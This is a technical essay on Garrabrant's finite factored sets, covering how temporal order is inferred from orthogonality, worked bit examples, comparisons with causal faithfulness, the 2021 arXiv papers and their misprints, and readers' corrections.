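The fundamental theorem starts from a set with a given factorization. Someone with data instead knows the possible outcomes and roughly how probable each one is, and wants to work out which variables come first. Garrabrant took up this problem in *Finite Factored Sets Inferring Time*, which he posted on 31 August 2021, two weeks after the proof of the theorem. He divides it into two steps, first inferring orthogonality from probabilities and then inferring time from orthogonality. He gives definitions and two worked examples with proofs for the second step, but for the first he relies on the fundamental theorem, which supplies only part of what is needed.

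### Models and orthogonality databases

Let $\Omega$ be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. These outcomes may not record everything that produced them, so Garrabrant looks for a *model* of $\Omega$ rather than a factorization of $\Omega$ itself. A model, written $(F, f)$, combines a finite factored set $F = (S, B)$ with a function $f$ that sends each element of $S$ to an outcome in $\Omega$. Several elements of $S$ may map to the same outcome, which means that they are different situations the observer can't tell apart. For example, the 32-element factored set for rain, wet ground and slippery ground is a model of the eight visible combinations.

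A variable $X$ on $\Omega$ is a partition of $\Omega$. It gives a partition $f^{-1}(X)$ of $S$, in which two elements are in the same part when $f$ sends them to the same part of $X$.

An *orthogonality database* is a pair $D = (O, N)$ of lists of triples $(X, Y, Z)$ of partitions of $\Omega$. $X$ and $Y$ must be orthogonal given $Z$ for every triple in $O$, and must not be for any triple in $N$. A model fits $D$ if the carried-over partitions meet all the conditions. The database is *consistent* if at least one model fits it, and *complete* if every possible triple is in one of the lists.

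$X$ is before $Y$ according to $D$, written $X <_D Y$, if $f^{-1}(X)$ is strictly before $f^{-1}(Y)$ in every model that fits $D$. This condition is demanding because models can be of any size and have any hidden structure. If no model fits $D$, every statement of this form is vacuously true, so each example needs a proof that $D$ is consistent as well as a proof of the order.

A complete database contains 3,375 triples for two bits and about 71 billion for three bits, which have 4,140 partitions. Garrabrant's examples need only two and six triples, respectively.

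### Example 1: two bits

The outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. $X$ is the first bit, $Y$ is the second, and $V$ records whether they are equal. The database has one triple in each list. The first says that $X$ and $V$ must be orthogonal, and the second that $V$ must not be orthogonal to itself, which means that $V$ is not constant.

The database is consistent, because $\Omega$ with the factors $X$ and $V$ fits it. To prove that $X <_D Y$, take any model that fits, and let $H_X$, $H_Y$ and $H_V$ be the histories of the carried-over partitions.

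1. $Y$ and $V$ together determine $X$, since anyone who knows the second bit and whether the bits match can work out the first. So $H_X \subseteq H_Y \cup H_V$.
2. $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal, so $H_X$ shares no factor with $H_V$. Therefore $H_X \subseteq H_Y$.
3. $X$ and $Y$ together determine $V$, so the same argument gives $H_V \subseteq H_Y$.
4. $V$ is not constant, so $H_V$ contains some factor $b$. This factor is in $H_Y$ but not in $H_X$, so $H_X$ is strictly smaller than $H_Y$.

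The post and the paper both print an intersection sign in place of the union in step 1. Read literally, the intersection would make $X$ constant in every model, but $X$ is not constant in the model that proves consistency. The rest of the proof makes sense only with the union.

Suppose $X$ is a bit sent over a telegraph line and $Y$ is the bit that arrives. The sender transmits a 1 in 30% of cases, and the line flips 20% of the 0s and 20% of the 1s.

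| | 0 arrives | 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **0 sent** | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| **1 sent** | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A 1 is sent with probability 0.3, and the sent and received bits match with probability 0.8. Both bits are 1 with probability 0.24, which equals $0.3 \times 0.8$, so the sent bit is independent of whether they match. The received bit is not independent of whether they match, because a 1 arrives with probability 0.38 and $0.38 \times 0.8$ is 0.304, not 0.24. If the independence reflects orthogonality, the sent bit comes before the received one.

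A causal graph on $X$ and $Y$ alone cannot order them, because any table of this kind satisfies

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ fit equally well, and neither graph forces any independence that could tell them apart. But the error rates differ by direction. Read forwards, the line has a single error rate of 20%. Read backwards, it would have to turn an arriving 1 into a sent 0 about 37% of the time, and an arriving 0 into a sent 1 about 10% of the time. The variable $V$ reflects this difference.

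A user of Pearl's method could add $V$ to the graph by hand. If there are no hidden variables, the only faithful graph then has arrows from $X$ and $V$ to $Y$, which gives the same order. So the gain in this example comes from considering $V$ at all. According to *Factored space models*, Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already based a method of causal discovery on independence between functions of variables, though only for two binary variables.

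Daniel Filan asked in the AXRP interview how much strict determinism matters, since a person's model of the world can be wrong and so is not a function of the world. Garrabrant accepted the point, but it doesn't affect this example, because $V$ is a function of the two bits by definition.

"Before" need not refer to events, however. Garrabrant also reads the example as a way to tell basic concepts from derived ones. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. He adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman and calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Color is independent of number, so by the same proof color comes before the bleen–grue distinction. It is sensible to treat color as the more fundamental concept, but the symbol didn't become blue before it became bleen.

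### Example 2: three bits

The outcomes are now the eight strings of three bits. $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the first, second and third bits, and $V$ records whether the first two are equal.

| Must be orthogonal | Must not be orthogonal |
|---|---|
| $X$ and $V$ | $X$ and $Z$ |
| $X$ and $Z$ given $Y$ | $V$ and $Z$ |
| $V$ and $Z$ given $Y$ | $Z$ and itself given $Y$ |

The last entry on the right means $Y$ does not determine $Z$. Garrabrant derives $X <_D Y <_D Z$ from these six conditions. In the telegraph example, a clerk would pass on the bit that arrives over a second line.

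His model for proving consistency has twelve elements, the eight three-bit strings and the four two-bit strings. Its factors are the first bit, whether the first two bits match, and a third factor with three values: the third bit is 0, is 1 or is missing. The function $f$ fills in a missing bit by copying the second, so the third factor determines whether the third bit becomes 0, 1 or a copy of the second. Once $Y$ is known, $Z$ depends only on the third factor, while the histories of $X$ and $V$ consist of the other two factors.

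A reader of the post proposed a smaller model, $\Omega$ itself with the factors $X$, $V$ and whether the second and third bits match. The model fits, but the reader gave the history of $X$ given $Y$ as $\{X\}$. It should be $\{X, V\}$, because fixing the value of $Y$ restricts which values of $X$ and $V$ can occur together. In the smaller model the second line must flip 0s and 1s equally often, while the twelve-element model allows the two error rates to differ.

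The proof that $X$ is before $Y$ is the same as in Example 1. The proof that $Y$ is before $Z$ is longer, but its idea is simple:

1. Fix a value of $Y$. The first bit now determines whether the first two match, and the reverse. Garrabrant shows that this ties all the factors in $H_Y$ together, so any conditional history contains either all of them or none.
2. The history of $X$ contains all of them. $Z$ is orthogonal to $X$ given $Y$, so its history contains none. The factors in $H_Y$ can therefore affect $Z$ only by changing $Y$.
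3. At least one of them does affect $Z$, because $X$ and $Z$ are not orthogonal. So for some setting of the factors outside $H_Y$, changing $Y$ changes $Z$.
4. Every factor in $H_Y$ can change $Y$ for some values of the others. With the outside factors set as in step 3, that also changes $Z$. Hence $H_Y \subseteq H_Z$.
5. $Y$ does not determine $Z$, so $H_Z$ contains at least one more factor.

Adding $V$ by hand no longer makes a faithful causal graph possible. A faithful graph cannot link two variables that are independent given some set of the others. $Z$ is independent of $X$ given $Y$, and of $V$ given $Y$. It is also independent of $Y$ given $X$ and $V$, because those two fix $Y$. So $Z$ cannot have any links. But $Z$ depends on $Y$, so it must have at least one link, and therefore no faithful graph on these four variables exists. In this case, the new framework draws a conclusion that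 the standard method cannot draw from the same variables.

### From one distribution to orthogonality

The fundamental theorem concerns independence in every product distribution on the factors, but data come from a single distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't quite establish that orthogonality data "can be inferred from probabilistic data", although the post begins by saying it does.

Orthogonal variables are independent in every such distribution, so if two variables are dependent in the data, they are not orthogonal in any model that could have produced the data. Apart from sampling error, an observed dependence therefore belongs in $N$, but an observed independence belongs in $O$ only if it is not a coincidence. Garrabrant had talked about distributions in "general position" in the interview, but none of the definitions or propositions on inferring time includes such an assumption.

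Dependences alone can never establish that one nonconstant variable is strictly before another. *Factored space models* notes that every distribution has a trivial model with one factor. In that model all nonconstant variables have the same history, so none is strictly before another. The trivial model also fits every dependence that could appear in data, since two variables can be dependent given $Z$ only if both still vary within some part of $Z$. Any order therefore has to be inferred from the independences, where the theorem helps least.

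The telegraph shows what can go wrong. Suppose the sender transmits 0s and 1s equally often, and the line still flips 20% of them.

| | 0 arrives | 1 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **0 sent** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **1 sent** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The table is now symmetric, and $V$ is independent of both $X$ and $Y$. Someone who recorded only the independence of $X$ and $V$ would conclude that $X$ is before $Y$, while someone who recorded only the independence of $Y$ and $V$ would conclude that $Y$ is before $X$. If the database contains both, no model fits. $X$ and $Y$ together determine $V$, so a history of $V$ that is disjoint from both of theirs must be empty. Only a constant variable has an empty history, and $V$ is not constant.

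### Why coincidences are rare

Let $p$ be the probability that the sender transmits a 1, and $q$ the probability that the line flips a bit. For the events "a 1 arrives" and "the bits match", the product of the probabilities minus the joint probability is

$$q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$, this expression is 0.064, the difference between 0.304 and 0.24. If the line sometimes errs and sometimes doesn't, the expression is zero only when $p = 1/2$. As with the two biased bits earlier, the coincidences form a line segment with zero area in the square of possible values of $p$ and $q$.

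The same holds in general. Take a model in which $X$ and $Y$ are not orthogonal given $Z$. By the fundamental theorem, the equation for conditional independence fails in some distribution on $F$, for some parts $x$, $y$ and $z$. Let $d$ be the difference between its two sides. A factor with $k$ parts has $k - 1$ free probabilities, because they add up to 1, so $d$ is a polynomial in finitely many free probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. It is not the zero polynomial, since it is nonzero in at least one distribution. The points where it vanishes have total volume zero, by induction on $n$:

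1. For $n = 1$, a nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, and finitely many points have no length.
2. For larger $n$, write $d$ as a polynomial in $p_n$ whose coefficients are polynomials in the other variables. At least one coefficient is not the zero polynomial.
3. By the induction hypothesis, that coefficient vanishes only on a set of volume zero in $n - 1$ dimensions.
4. For any other choice of $p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}$, $d$ is a nonzero polynomial in $p_n$ alone and has finitely many roots. Summed over all choices, these roots have no volume.

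A finite set has finitely many triples of partitions, and the union of finitely many sets of volume zero has volume zero. So if the probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the independences are exactly the orthogonalities. In a related result, *Factored space models* shows that if $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ throughout some open set of product distributions, however small, then they are structurally independent given $Z$.

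### The comparison with faithfulness

The assumption that the data contain no coincidences is the counterpart of faithfulness, which is usually defended with the same argument about polynomials. *Factored space models* makes the parallel explicit by extending the term *perfect map* from graphs to its own models. In a perfect map, the structural independences among a chosen family of variables exactly match the independences in the data.

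The new assumption can still hold when variables are related deterministically, whereas faithfulness then fails for every available graph. But the new assumption has to rule out coincidences among more variables. Someone who draws a graph assumes there are none among a given list of variables, while Garrabrant wants to consider every variable that can be defined on the outcomes, any of which could be involved in a coincidence.

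Probabilities also aren't always drawn at random from a continuous distribution. People build fair coins and symmetric devices on purpose, and encryption can depend on an exact coincidence. *Factored space models* gives an example in which combining a message with a string of uniformly random bits produces a result that is independent of the message. For one bit of a biased message, this is the symmetric telegraph again, with the key as $X$, the encrypted bit as $Y$ and the message as $V$. The table for the key and encrypted bit does not show which came first.

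No factored set can reproduce the independences of the uniform distribution on four elements. Garrabrant describes this as a major obstacle to one of his intended applications, inferring causal relations between logical statements from the probabilities a reasoner gives them. He expects the distribution to turn up there often, at least approximately.

Even without exact coincidences, dependent variables can look independent in a finite sample. If the first of two coins is fair and the second lands heads 51% of the time, the correlation between the first coin and whether the two match is only 0.02, which takes about 10,000 pairs of tosses to reach two standard errors. In a smaller sample the variables would probably look independent. *Factored space models* uses a 51% coin to show how fragile such an independence is, but it biases the wrong coin, because the first coin depends on the match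 only if the second is biased.

### The missing theorem and algorithm

Garrabrant's paper proves that two particular databases imply a temporal order. It has no general theorem about which databases imply one, and it does not prove that enough data would guarantee recovering the true order.

Such a guarantee would need further conditions. Suppose the telegraph flips 1s more often than 0s. The sent bit still comes first, and a factored set can represent this with one factor for the sent bit and another for the line's behavior. But $X$ is no longer independent of $V$, and in general there is no other informative independence to use instead. The trivial one-factor model then fits even the complete database, so the order of $X$ and $Y$ can't be inferred.

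Garrabrant also leaves open whether the problem is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always determines in finite time whether a given order follows from a given database. A computer could check models of increasing size and would eventually find any model that fits the database but violates the order. If the order does follow, the search never ends, because there is always a larger model to check. The search could stop at an upper bound on size if one could prove that every larger model has the same relations in time as some model below the bound. To show that an order does follow, he suggests formalizing the reasoning in the two examples and searching for proofs of that form.

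A decision procedure might still be too slow to use. Up to renaming, a twelve-element set has only four factorizations, but there are $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, functions from it to the eight outcomes of Example 2. Many of these are equivalent by symmetry, but checking functions one by one would soon become impractical for larger sets. Garrabrant wrote that it was unclear whether the search for proofs could be made efficient, and hoped that a better understanding of the problem might lead to another method.

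Garrabrant also proposed two changes to the problem. One is to let $f$ be undefined for some elements of $S$, to represent data that have passed through a filter. This allows more models, so fewer conclusions follow. The other is to skip orthogonality and infer time directly from the probabilities. If a large factored set maps at random to a much smaller set of outcomes, there will probably be no informative orthogonalities. But $n$ binary factors have only $n$ free probabilities. With three binary factors and six outcomes, for example, the distributions the model can produce form a set of at most three dimensions within a five-dimensional space. The position of the observed distribution in that space could therefore reveal something about the factors, though he gives no method for extracting this information.

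### Work on inference since 2021

In January 2023 David Reber asked on LessWrong about using finite factored sets for causal representation learning, the problem of finding meaningful variables in raw data. He wanted to know whether an algorithm based on the framework could learn objects from a video or identify concepts inside a language model. A commenter working on the framework replied that a proof of decidability for the finite case was being written up, that efficient inference would probably come next, and that the results would probably appear in about a month under the name "Logical Time Theory".

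As of July 2026, LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag has no post with that name, and none whose title announces a decidability proof or an inference algorithm. Mayer's list, which has five posts as of August 2026, doesn't include one either. A proof may exist unpublished or under another title. *Factored space models*, from December 2024, strengthens the link between independence and structure, but its main text has no procedure for inferring a model from data. The two examples of August 2021 remain the main published evidence that the framework can be used to infer time.

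## What changed in the arXiv papers of September 2021

Garrabrant announced both papers on 24 September 2021 in a two-sentence forum post that linked to them. He called the factored sets paper "approximately identical" to his sequence of posts, and wrote that Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the Cartesian frames paper for philosophers.

Garrabrant is the sole author of the factored-set paper, whose first version is dated 23 September 2021 and classed under cs.AI, arXiv's section for artificial intelligence. He submitted *Cartesian Frames*, written with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, a day earlier. Its only subject class is math.CT, category theory, although its intended readers were philosophers. One aggregator dates the paper to June 2025, but an undated copy of its arXiv record lists only the version of 22 September 2021, so a later revision is unconfirmed.

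| | Factored sets | Cartesian frames |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and their numbers | Frames as Chu spaces, levels of description, agents acting together |
| **Dropped** | Readers' comments, links between posts, an occasional connecting sentence | Observation and time do not appear in the abstract |
| **Added** | Table of contents, reference list, funding note | A discussion of decision theory and formal epistemology |
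| **Restated** | "Sequence" and "post" become "paper" and "section" | The exposition, now in terms of sets of acts |

### The factored-set paper and the posts

In both versions, the introduction and the section on factorizations contain Definitions 1 to 15, Propositions 1 to 9, Theorem 1 and its corollary, and the section on inferring time contains Definitions 38 to 45 and Propositions 33 to 36. The numbering continues from post to post, so the posts in between cover the same range of numbers as the paper. The paper has 50 definitions, 36 propositions, three lemmas and three theorems. The fundamental theorem is Theorem 3 in both versions.

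The edits to the text are tiny. In the introduction, "formally" became "technically". Garrabrant cut a sentence before Proposition 3 explaining that the factors are enough to tell any two elements apart, and he removed the sentence at the end of each section that introduced the next post. He kept his asides, such as calling the bound in Proposition 6 "horrible". That bound limits the number of factors of a set $S$ to $2^{2^{|S|}}$, which has 78 digits when $S$ has eight elements. Proposition 9 lowers the limit to the number of prime factors of $|S|$, counting repeats, which is three for eight elements.

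The paper also repeats typing errors from the post *Finite Factored Sets Inferring Time*. Both have "one might except" for "one might expect". In the proof of Proposition 36, both introduce an element as $b_y$ and then call it $b_Y$, and both write one history with a lowercase $h$ where the rest of the proof uses a capital. These errors are harmless, but they show that this part of the paper is the post in another format, so the paper adds almost nothing to the evidence that the fundamental theorem is true.

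The ten references are a real addition, but they cover little of the related work. Three are LessWrong posts, two are arXiv preprints by Garrabrant and colleagues, and only one, Pearl's *Causality*, is about causal inference. The list has nothing on the variant of d-separation for deterministic variables, or on earlier methods that use independence between functions of variables. A specialist would probably have asked for both. Garrabrant cites his October 2020 forum post on Cartesian frames rather than the paper on them he had submitted the day before.

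### The paper and the talk

The differences from the May talk are much larger, although most of them were already in the posts. The paper has proofs for the main claims that the talk only stated:

| Claim in the talk or the discussion of it | In the paper |
|---|---|
| Every partition has a history | Proposition 12, with a proof |
| Every partition has a conditional history | Proposition 22, with a proof |
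| $X$ is before $Y$ when everything orthogonal to $Y$ is orthogonal to $X$ | Proposition 17, with a proof |
| Conditional orthogonality obeys five rules | Theorem 2, with a proof |
| The fundamental theorem | Theorem 3, with a proof |
| The two-bit example of inferring time | Propositions 33 and 34, with proofs |
| The number of factorizations of a set | The same table of numbers, without a general formula |
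| The theorem probably extends to infinite sets with finitely many factors | Conjecture 1 |
| The order of cells in the Game of Life | Not included |
| Every causal graph converts into a factored set | Not included |

The last omission, the conversion of Pearl's graphs into factored sets, matters most. In May, Garrabrant said he believed that this conversion preserves both d-separation and the order in time. A proof would make precise the claim that factored sets do at least as much as Pearl's graphs. The paper compares the two only informally, in its introduction, where "before" corresponds to a directed path between nodes and orthogonality to having no common ancestor. Garrabrant then develops the theory without graphs.

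He also left his personal motivation out of the paper. According to MIRI's transcript, he told his audience that the subject excited him about as much as logical induction, an earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and he spoke about existential risk. The paper opens with Pearl and mentions agents only as a possible application.

The definition of history changed form. In the talk, the history of $X$ was the smallest set of factors whose values determine the part of $X$. The paper uses the chimera function instead, which builds $\chi_C(s, t)$ by taking the factors in $C$ from $s$ and the rest from $t$. A set of factors $C$ *generates* $X$ if

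$$\chi_C(x, S) = x \quad \text{for every part } x \text{ of } X.$$

In words, if we keep the values on $C$ of any element of $x$ and replace its other values with those of any element of $S$, the result must still be in $x$. Proposition 10 lists seven equivalent conditions, the last of which is the one from the talk.

This version is better for conditioning because one equation covers both requirements of a conditional history. For an event $E$, we replace $S$ with $E$ and require $\chi_C(x, E) = x$ for every part $x$ of $X \mid E$. This ensures that $C$ determines $X$ within $E$ and that mixing elements of $E$ along $C$ always gives an element of $E$.

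The paper also describes orthogonality and time without using histories. By Proposition 14, $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal exactly when the factors can be divided into two groups, one of which determines $X$ and the other $Y$. Proposition 19 reverses the definition of time by expressing history in terms of "before". If $S$ is nonempty, the history of $X$ consists of exactly the factors that are before $X$. Garrabrant admits that this is circular as a definition, since he had defined "before" using histories, but he thinks it partly justifies the names.

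### Agents in the applications section

The paper's last section covers inference, infinite sets and embedded agency. Garrabrant warns that it is much more speculative than the rest and that some of its research directions will very likely be dead ends. The part on embedded agency returns to the questions behind Cartesian frames, this time with formal definitions.

The first definition is of observation. Let $A$ be a partition that represents an agent's options, and let $W$ represent everything about the world that the agent cares about. $A$ *observes* an event $E$ with respect to $W$ if two conditions hold:

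1. $A$ is orthogonal to whether $E$ happens.
2. $A$ is orthogonal to $W$ given that $E$ does not happen.

The agent can then safely assume that $E$ holds. Its choice can't affect whether $E$ holds, and if $E$ doesn't hold, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

In two well-known puzzles, the agent doesn't count as observing what it sees, because each puzzle violates one of the conditions. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a clear box with money only if it expects the agent to make a particular choice. The agent can see the money, but its choice is entangled with whether the money is there, so the first condition fails. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, and on heads it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The toss doesn't depend on the agent,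 but the agent's policy for tails affects what happens on heads, so the second condition fails.

In Cartesian frames, an agent that observes an event also observes its complement. This is no longer true under the new definition. For example, an agent that never exists if a meteor strikes observed both "meteor" and "no meteor" in the earlier theory. It now observes only "no meteor", because its choice has no effect if the meteor strikes but matters a great deal if it doesn't. This result is easier to accept, since such an agent can reasonably plan as if there were no meteor but not as if there were one.

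To observe a whole variable, an agent must divide into subagents, one for each value, and each subagent must affect $W$ only when the variable has the value assigned to that subagent. In the umbrella example, the factors are the weather, the agent's choice if it rains and its choice if it is sunny. The world $W$ consists of the weather and whether the agent has an umbrella. The two choices give the agent four options, the same four as the rows of the forecast frame.

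- The choice for rain is a subagent that has no effect on $W$ when the sun shines.
- The choice for sun is a subagent that has no effect on $W$ when it rains.
- Together they make up the whole agent, so the agent observes the weather.

Without a forecast, the agent's only choice is whether to take an umbrella, and that choice affects $W$ in either weather. The only coarsenings of a two-way choice are the choice itself and the trivial partition. The choice itself fails the condition, and trivial partitions can't combine to make the agent, so this agent doesn't observe the weather. Both answers agree with those from Cartesian frames.

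The section also defines counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened if something had been different. One natural way to answer them uses the chimera function, which takes the actual element $t$ and replaces its values on the factors in $C$ with those of some other element $s$. This works for a factor, but not for every partition. For example, with three bits, the question of what would have happened if the parity of the first two had been different has two answers, because flipping either bit would change the parity.

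Garrabrant calls $X$ *counterfactable* if $X$ contains as much information as all the factors in its history together. The first bit is counterfactable, but the parity of the first two bits is not. He also defines a weaker condition, under which $X$ is counterfactable *relative to* $W$ if the factors in $X$'s history are orthogonal to $W$ given $X$. For example, if $X$ is the parity of the first two bits and $W$ is the parity of all three, then $W$ depends only on the third bit once $X$ is fixed, so it doesn't matter which of the first two bits someone flips to change $X$. It does matter if $W$ is the first bit. Garrabrant thinks this helps explain why some counterfactuals seem clear and others seem badly defined.

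Several shorter proposals are less developed:

- **Causal loops.** The paper returns to the loops that Garrabrant had discussed with AXRP, and places an agent's model of the effects before its decision and the effects themselves after it.
- **Conditional time.** $X$ is before $Y$ given $E$ if its conditional history is strictly smaller. The first of two bits is strictly before their parity, but given that the second bit is 0, the two partitions coincide and neither is strictly before the other. Garrabrant isn't sure that this notion means anything important.
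- **Continuous time.** Pearl's graphs depend on direct causes, which are hard to identify when there is always another moment in between. "Before" is closer to ancestry than to parenthood, so Garrabrant hopes that an infinite version of the theory could be useful in physics.
- **Abstraction.** A simple description $Y$ of a complicated structure $X$ may be a good one if $X$ is orthogonal, given $Y$, to everything the agent cares about.

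None of these has a theorem behind it in the paper.

Garrabrant also writes in this section that factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time, while the older Cartesian frames "mostly" fail to. He does show how to carry over some of the older theory's structure. If one agent is a multiplicative subagent of another, as a member is of a team, a factored set with three factors can represent both. One factor represents the subagent, and that factor and a second one together represent the larger agent.

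### Slips in the factored-set paper

Several proofs contain misprints that the posts share:

| Proof of | Printed | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | A value that is a part | A value that is a pair, the factor and the part |
| Proposition 34 | $H_X \subseteq H_Y \cap H_V$ | $H_X \subseteq H_Y \cup H_V$ |
| Proposition 36 | $X$ and $Y$ must be orthogonal | $X$ and $V$ must be orthogonal |
| Proposition 36 | $Y$ and $Z$ must not be orthogonal | $V$ and $Z$ must not be orthogonal |

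The misprint in Theorem 1 affects only the notation, and Garrabrant can't have meant the intersection sign in Proposition 34, since it would make $X$ constant. The paper's Proposition 13 gives the correct rule, that the history of a common refinement is the union of the histories. The corresponding step in Proposition 36 has the right sign.

In the proof of Proposition 36, on the three-bit example, Garrabrant twice writes $Y$ where he should write $V$. The first time, he cites a condition that $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal. The database has no such condition, and no model of it could satisfy one, because the history of $X$ is nonempty and contained in the history of $Y$. The second time, he cites a dependence between $Y$ and $Z$ to show that $H_V$ is nonempty, but that dependence isn't enough. The database does contain both conditions with $V$ in place of $Y$. With those two letters changed,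 the proof is correct and the conclusion, $X <_D Y <_D Z$, still holds.

A machine-converted copy of the paper has two more small errors, in Propositions 21 and 29. Both are probably in the original, because they affect the structure of a sentence and a formula, whereas conversion errors are often single misread symbols.

Proposition 21 lists basic properties of generating sets within an event. The proof of the first four parts uses an equivalent definition from Proposition 20, but it includes only the requirement that the factors in $C$ determine $X$ and omits the requirement that mixing along $C$ stays inside $E$. The sentence closely resembles one in the proof of Proposition 11, where there is no event and the shorter condition is correct, so Garrabrant may have copied it from there.

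The four parts are still true:

1. *If $C$ generates $Y$ and $X$ is coarser than $Y$, then $C$ generates $X$.* The missing requirement involves only $C$ and $E$, so it carries over from $Y$ to $X$.
2. *If $C$ generates both $X$ and $Y$, it generates their common refinement.* The same reason applies.
3. *The set of all factors generates every $X$.* The proof of this part uses the full definition anyway.
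4. *The empty set generates $X$ exactly when $X$ is trivial.* Mixing along the empty set returns the second element unchanged, so it never leaves $E$.

The missing requirement matters most in the fifth part, which shows that the intersection of two generating sets also generates $X$. The proof of that part includes a complete version of the condition.

The slip in Proposition 29 is closer to the fundamental theorem. This proposition shows that every event divides the factors into separate blocks, and the proof needs the fact that if an event $E$ splits along $C_0$ and along $C_1$, it also splits along their intersection. The printed argument begins with

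$$\chi_{C_0 \cap C_1}(E, E) = \chi_{C_0}(E, \chi_{C_1}(E, E)).$$

The right-hand side has the form for a union, and the equation is not true in general. Suppose $E$ is $\{00, 11\}$ and $C_0$ and $C_1$ each contain a different factor. Their intersection is empty, so the left side is $E$, but the right side is the set of all four strings.

The proposition holds, and the identity for intersections, $\chi_{C_0 \cap C_1}(s, t) = \chi_{C_0}(\chi_{C_1}(s, t), t)$, repairs its proof, because both mixtures on the right are in $E$ when $s$ and $t$ are.

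None of these slips affects a result, and a careful reader could correct each of them in a few minutes, but they suggest that the text was only lightly proofread. Garrabrant thanks the same eight people for discussion and feedback in both versions. None of them caught the misprints in Propositions 34 and 36, which also went uncorrected in the three weeks between the last post and the paper.

### Cartesian frames for philosophers

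The forum posts introduced a frame as a way to describe an agent without fixing its boundary or its inputs and outputs in advance. The arXiv paper *Cartesian Frames* starts instead from the idea that an agent can freely choose from a set of available actions, and its theory provides tools for manipulating "sets of acts".

In Leonard Savage's classical decision theory, an "act" is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Each row of a Cartesian frame is also such a function, from environment options to worlds. Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences over every possible act, including ones that nobody could carry out. With two kinds of weather and the four worlds of the umbrella example, there are $4^2 = 16$ functions, including one that assigns a sunny world to rainy weather. The forecast frame contains only four of the sixteen, and the no-forecast frame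 only two. A frame would therefore interest a decision theorist because it specifies which acts are available.

Three themes of the sequence are prominent in the new version. Herrmann, Lopez-Wild and Garrabrant use Chu spaces to develop a calculus of sets of actions. They study how those sets change with the level of description, the subject of the fifth post, and how the actions of several agents combine when the agents work together, as in the tensor. The discussion of decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, is new. They present it as a perspective that the framework might offer, not as solved problems.

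The abstract mentions neither observation nor time, although Garrabrant covered both at length in the sequence. The posts contain the eight definitions of observability and the theorem about observables growing over time. Readers who use them will also need the comments, which correct the false claim about controllables and the proof about tensors.

In June 2021, Garrabrant told AXRP that he was dissatisfied with Cartesian frames because they assume that every agent option can be combined with every environment option. The September paper on Cartesian frames, written for philosophers, starts from the free choice behind that assumption. The two positions are compatible, because free choice among acts is a normal assumption in decision theory and the paper doesn't set out to explain where it comes from. The timing was still slightly awkward, because Garrabrant had by then largely moved on to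 finite factored sets.

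## What readers, referees and proof assistants have checked

Garrabrant's paper reprinted the proofs from his posts, misprints included, so any further evidence that they are correct has to come from people who read them. Most of the public discussion took place in the comments on the transcript of the talk. As of July 2026, LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* tag shows 97 comments on the transcript and 21 on the six later posts combined.

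Garrabrant thanks eight people for commenting on the paper before it came out, but doesn't say who read which part. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Andrew Critch had written the 2016 logical induction paper with him, and Rob Bensinger joined him in posting the annotated transcript of the talk's second session. Critch and Ramana Kumar had asked him questions during the talk. The other four are Sam Eisenstat, Claire Wang, Alex Appel and Xiaoyu He. One or more of the eight may have checked the full proof, but the acknowledgment doesn't establish this, and several of them were close colleagues of his.

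### Corrections to the talk

Readers of the Cartesian frames posts had found a false claim about control and a faulty step in a long proof. Their corrections to the talk on factored sets were smaller, and most of the main proofs weren't yet public.

One reader noticed a missing "not" in the two-bit example, where $V$ records whether the bits are equal. Garrabrant had apparently said aloud that $V$ is orthogonal to itself, but the second rule in the database says that it is not. The published transcript has the correct version. If $V$ were orthogonal to itself, the two bits would always match or always differ, and neither could come strictly before the other.

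Another reader objected that both conditions in the definition of conditional history hold automatically when $E = S$, so that every variable would have an empty history, even though conditioning on the whole set $S$ should change nothing. The objection fails against the definition that Garrabrant uses in his proofs. Only the second condition holds automatically, because mixing two elements of $S$ can't lead outside $S$. The first still requires the chosen factors to determine $X$, which is the ordinary definition of history. With three bits, for example, the first bit has the history $\{b_1\}$ whether or not one conditions on $S$.

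A third objection was stronger. Garrabrant had said in the talk that if $X$ is independent of whether $X$ and $Y$ match, we can conclude that $X$ is before $Y$. A reader suggested letting $X$ be "this person is taller than the median" and $Y$ "this person is older than the median". Let $a$ be the share of people who are above both medians. Half the population is above each median, which fixes the rest of the table:

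| | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| **Taller** | $a$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} - a$ |
| **Shorter** | $\tfrac{1}{2} - a$ | $a$ |

The two answers match with probability $2a$. A person is taller than the median and has matching answers with probability $a$, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2a$. So height is independent of the match, whatever $a$ is, and by symmetry so is age. The rule as spoken would therefore put height and age each before the other.

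The symmetric telegraph involves the same kind of coincidence, but with medians it comes from how someone chose to divide the data. The formal result still holds because it starts from orthogonality, which independence in one distribution doesn't guarantee. Still, the reader had found a real gap between what Garrabrant said and what he proved, and went on to ask which real-world cases are free of such coincidences. Checking the theorem can't answer that question because it is about applications.

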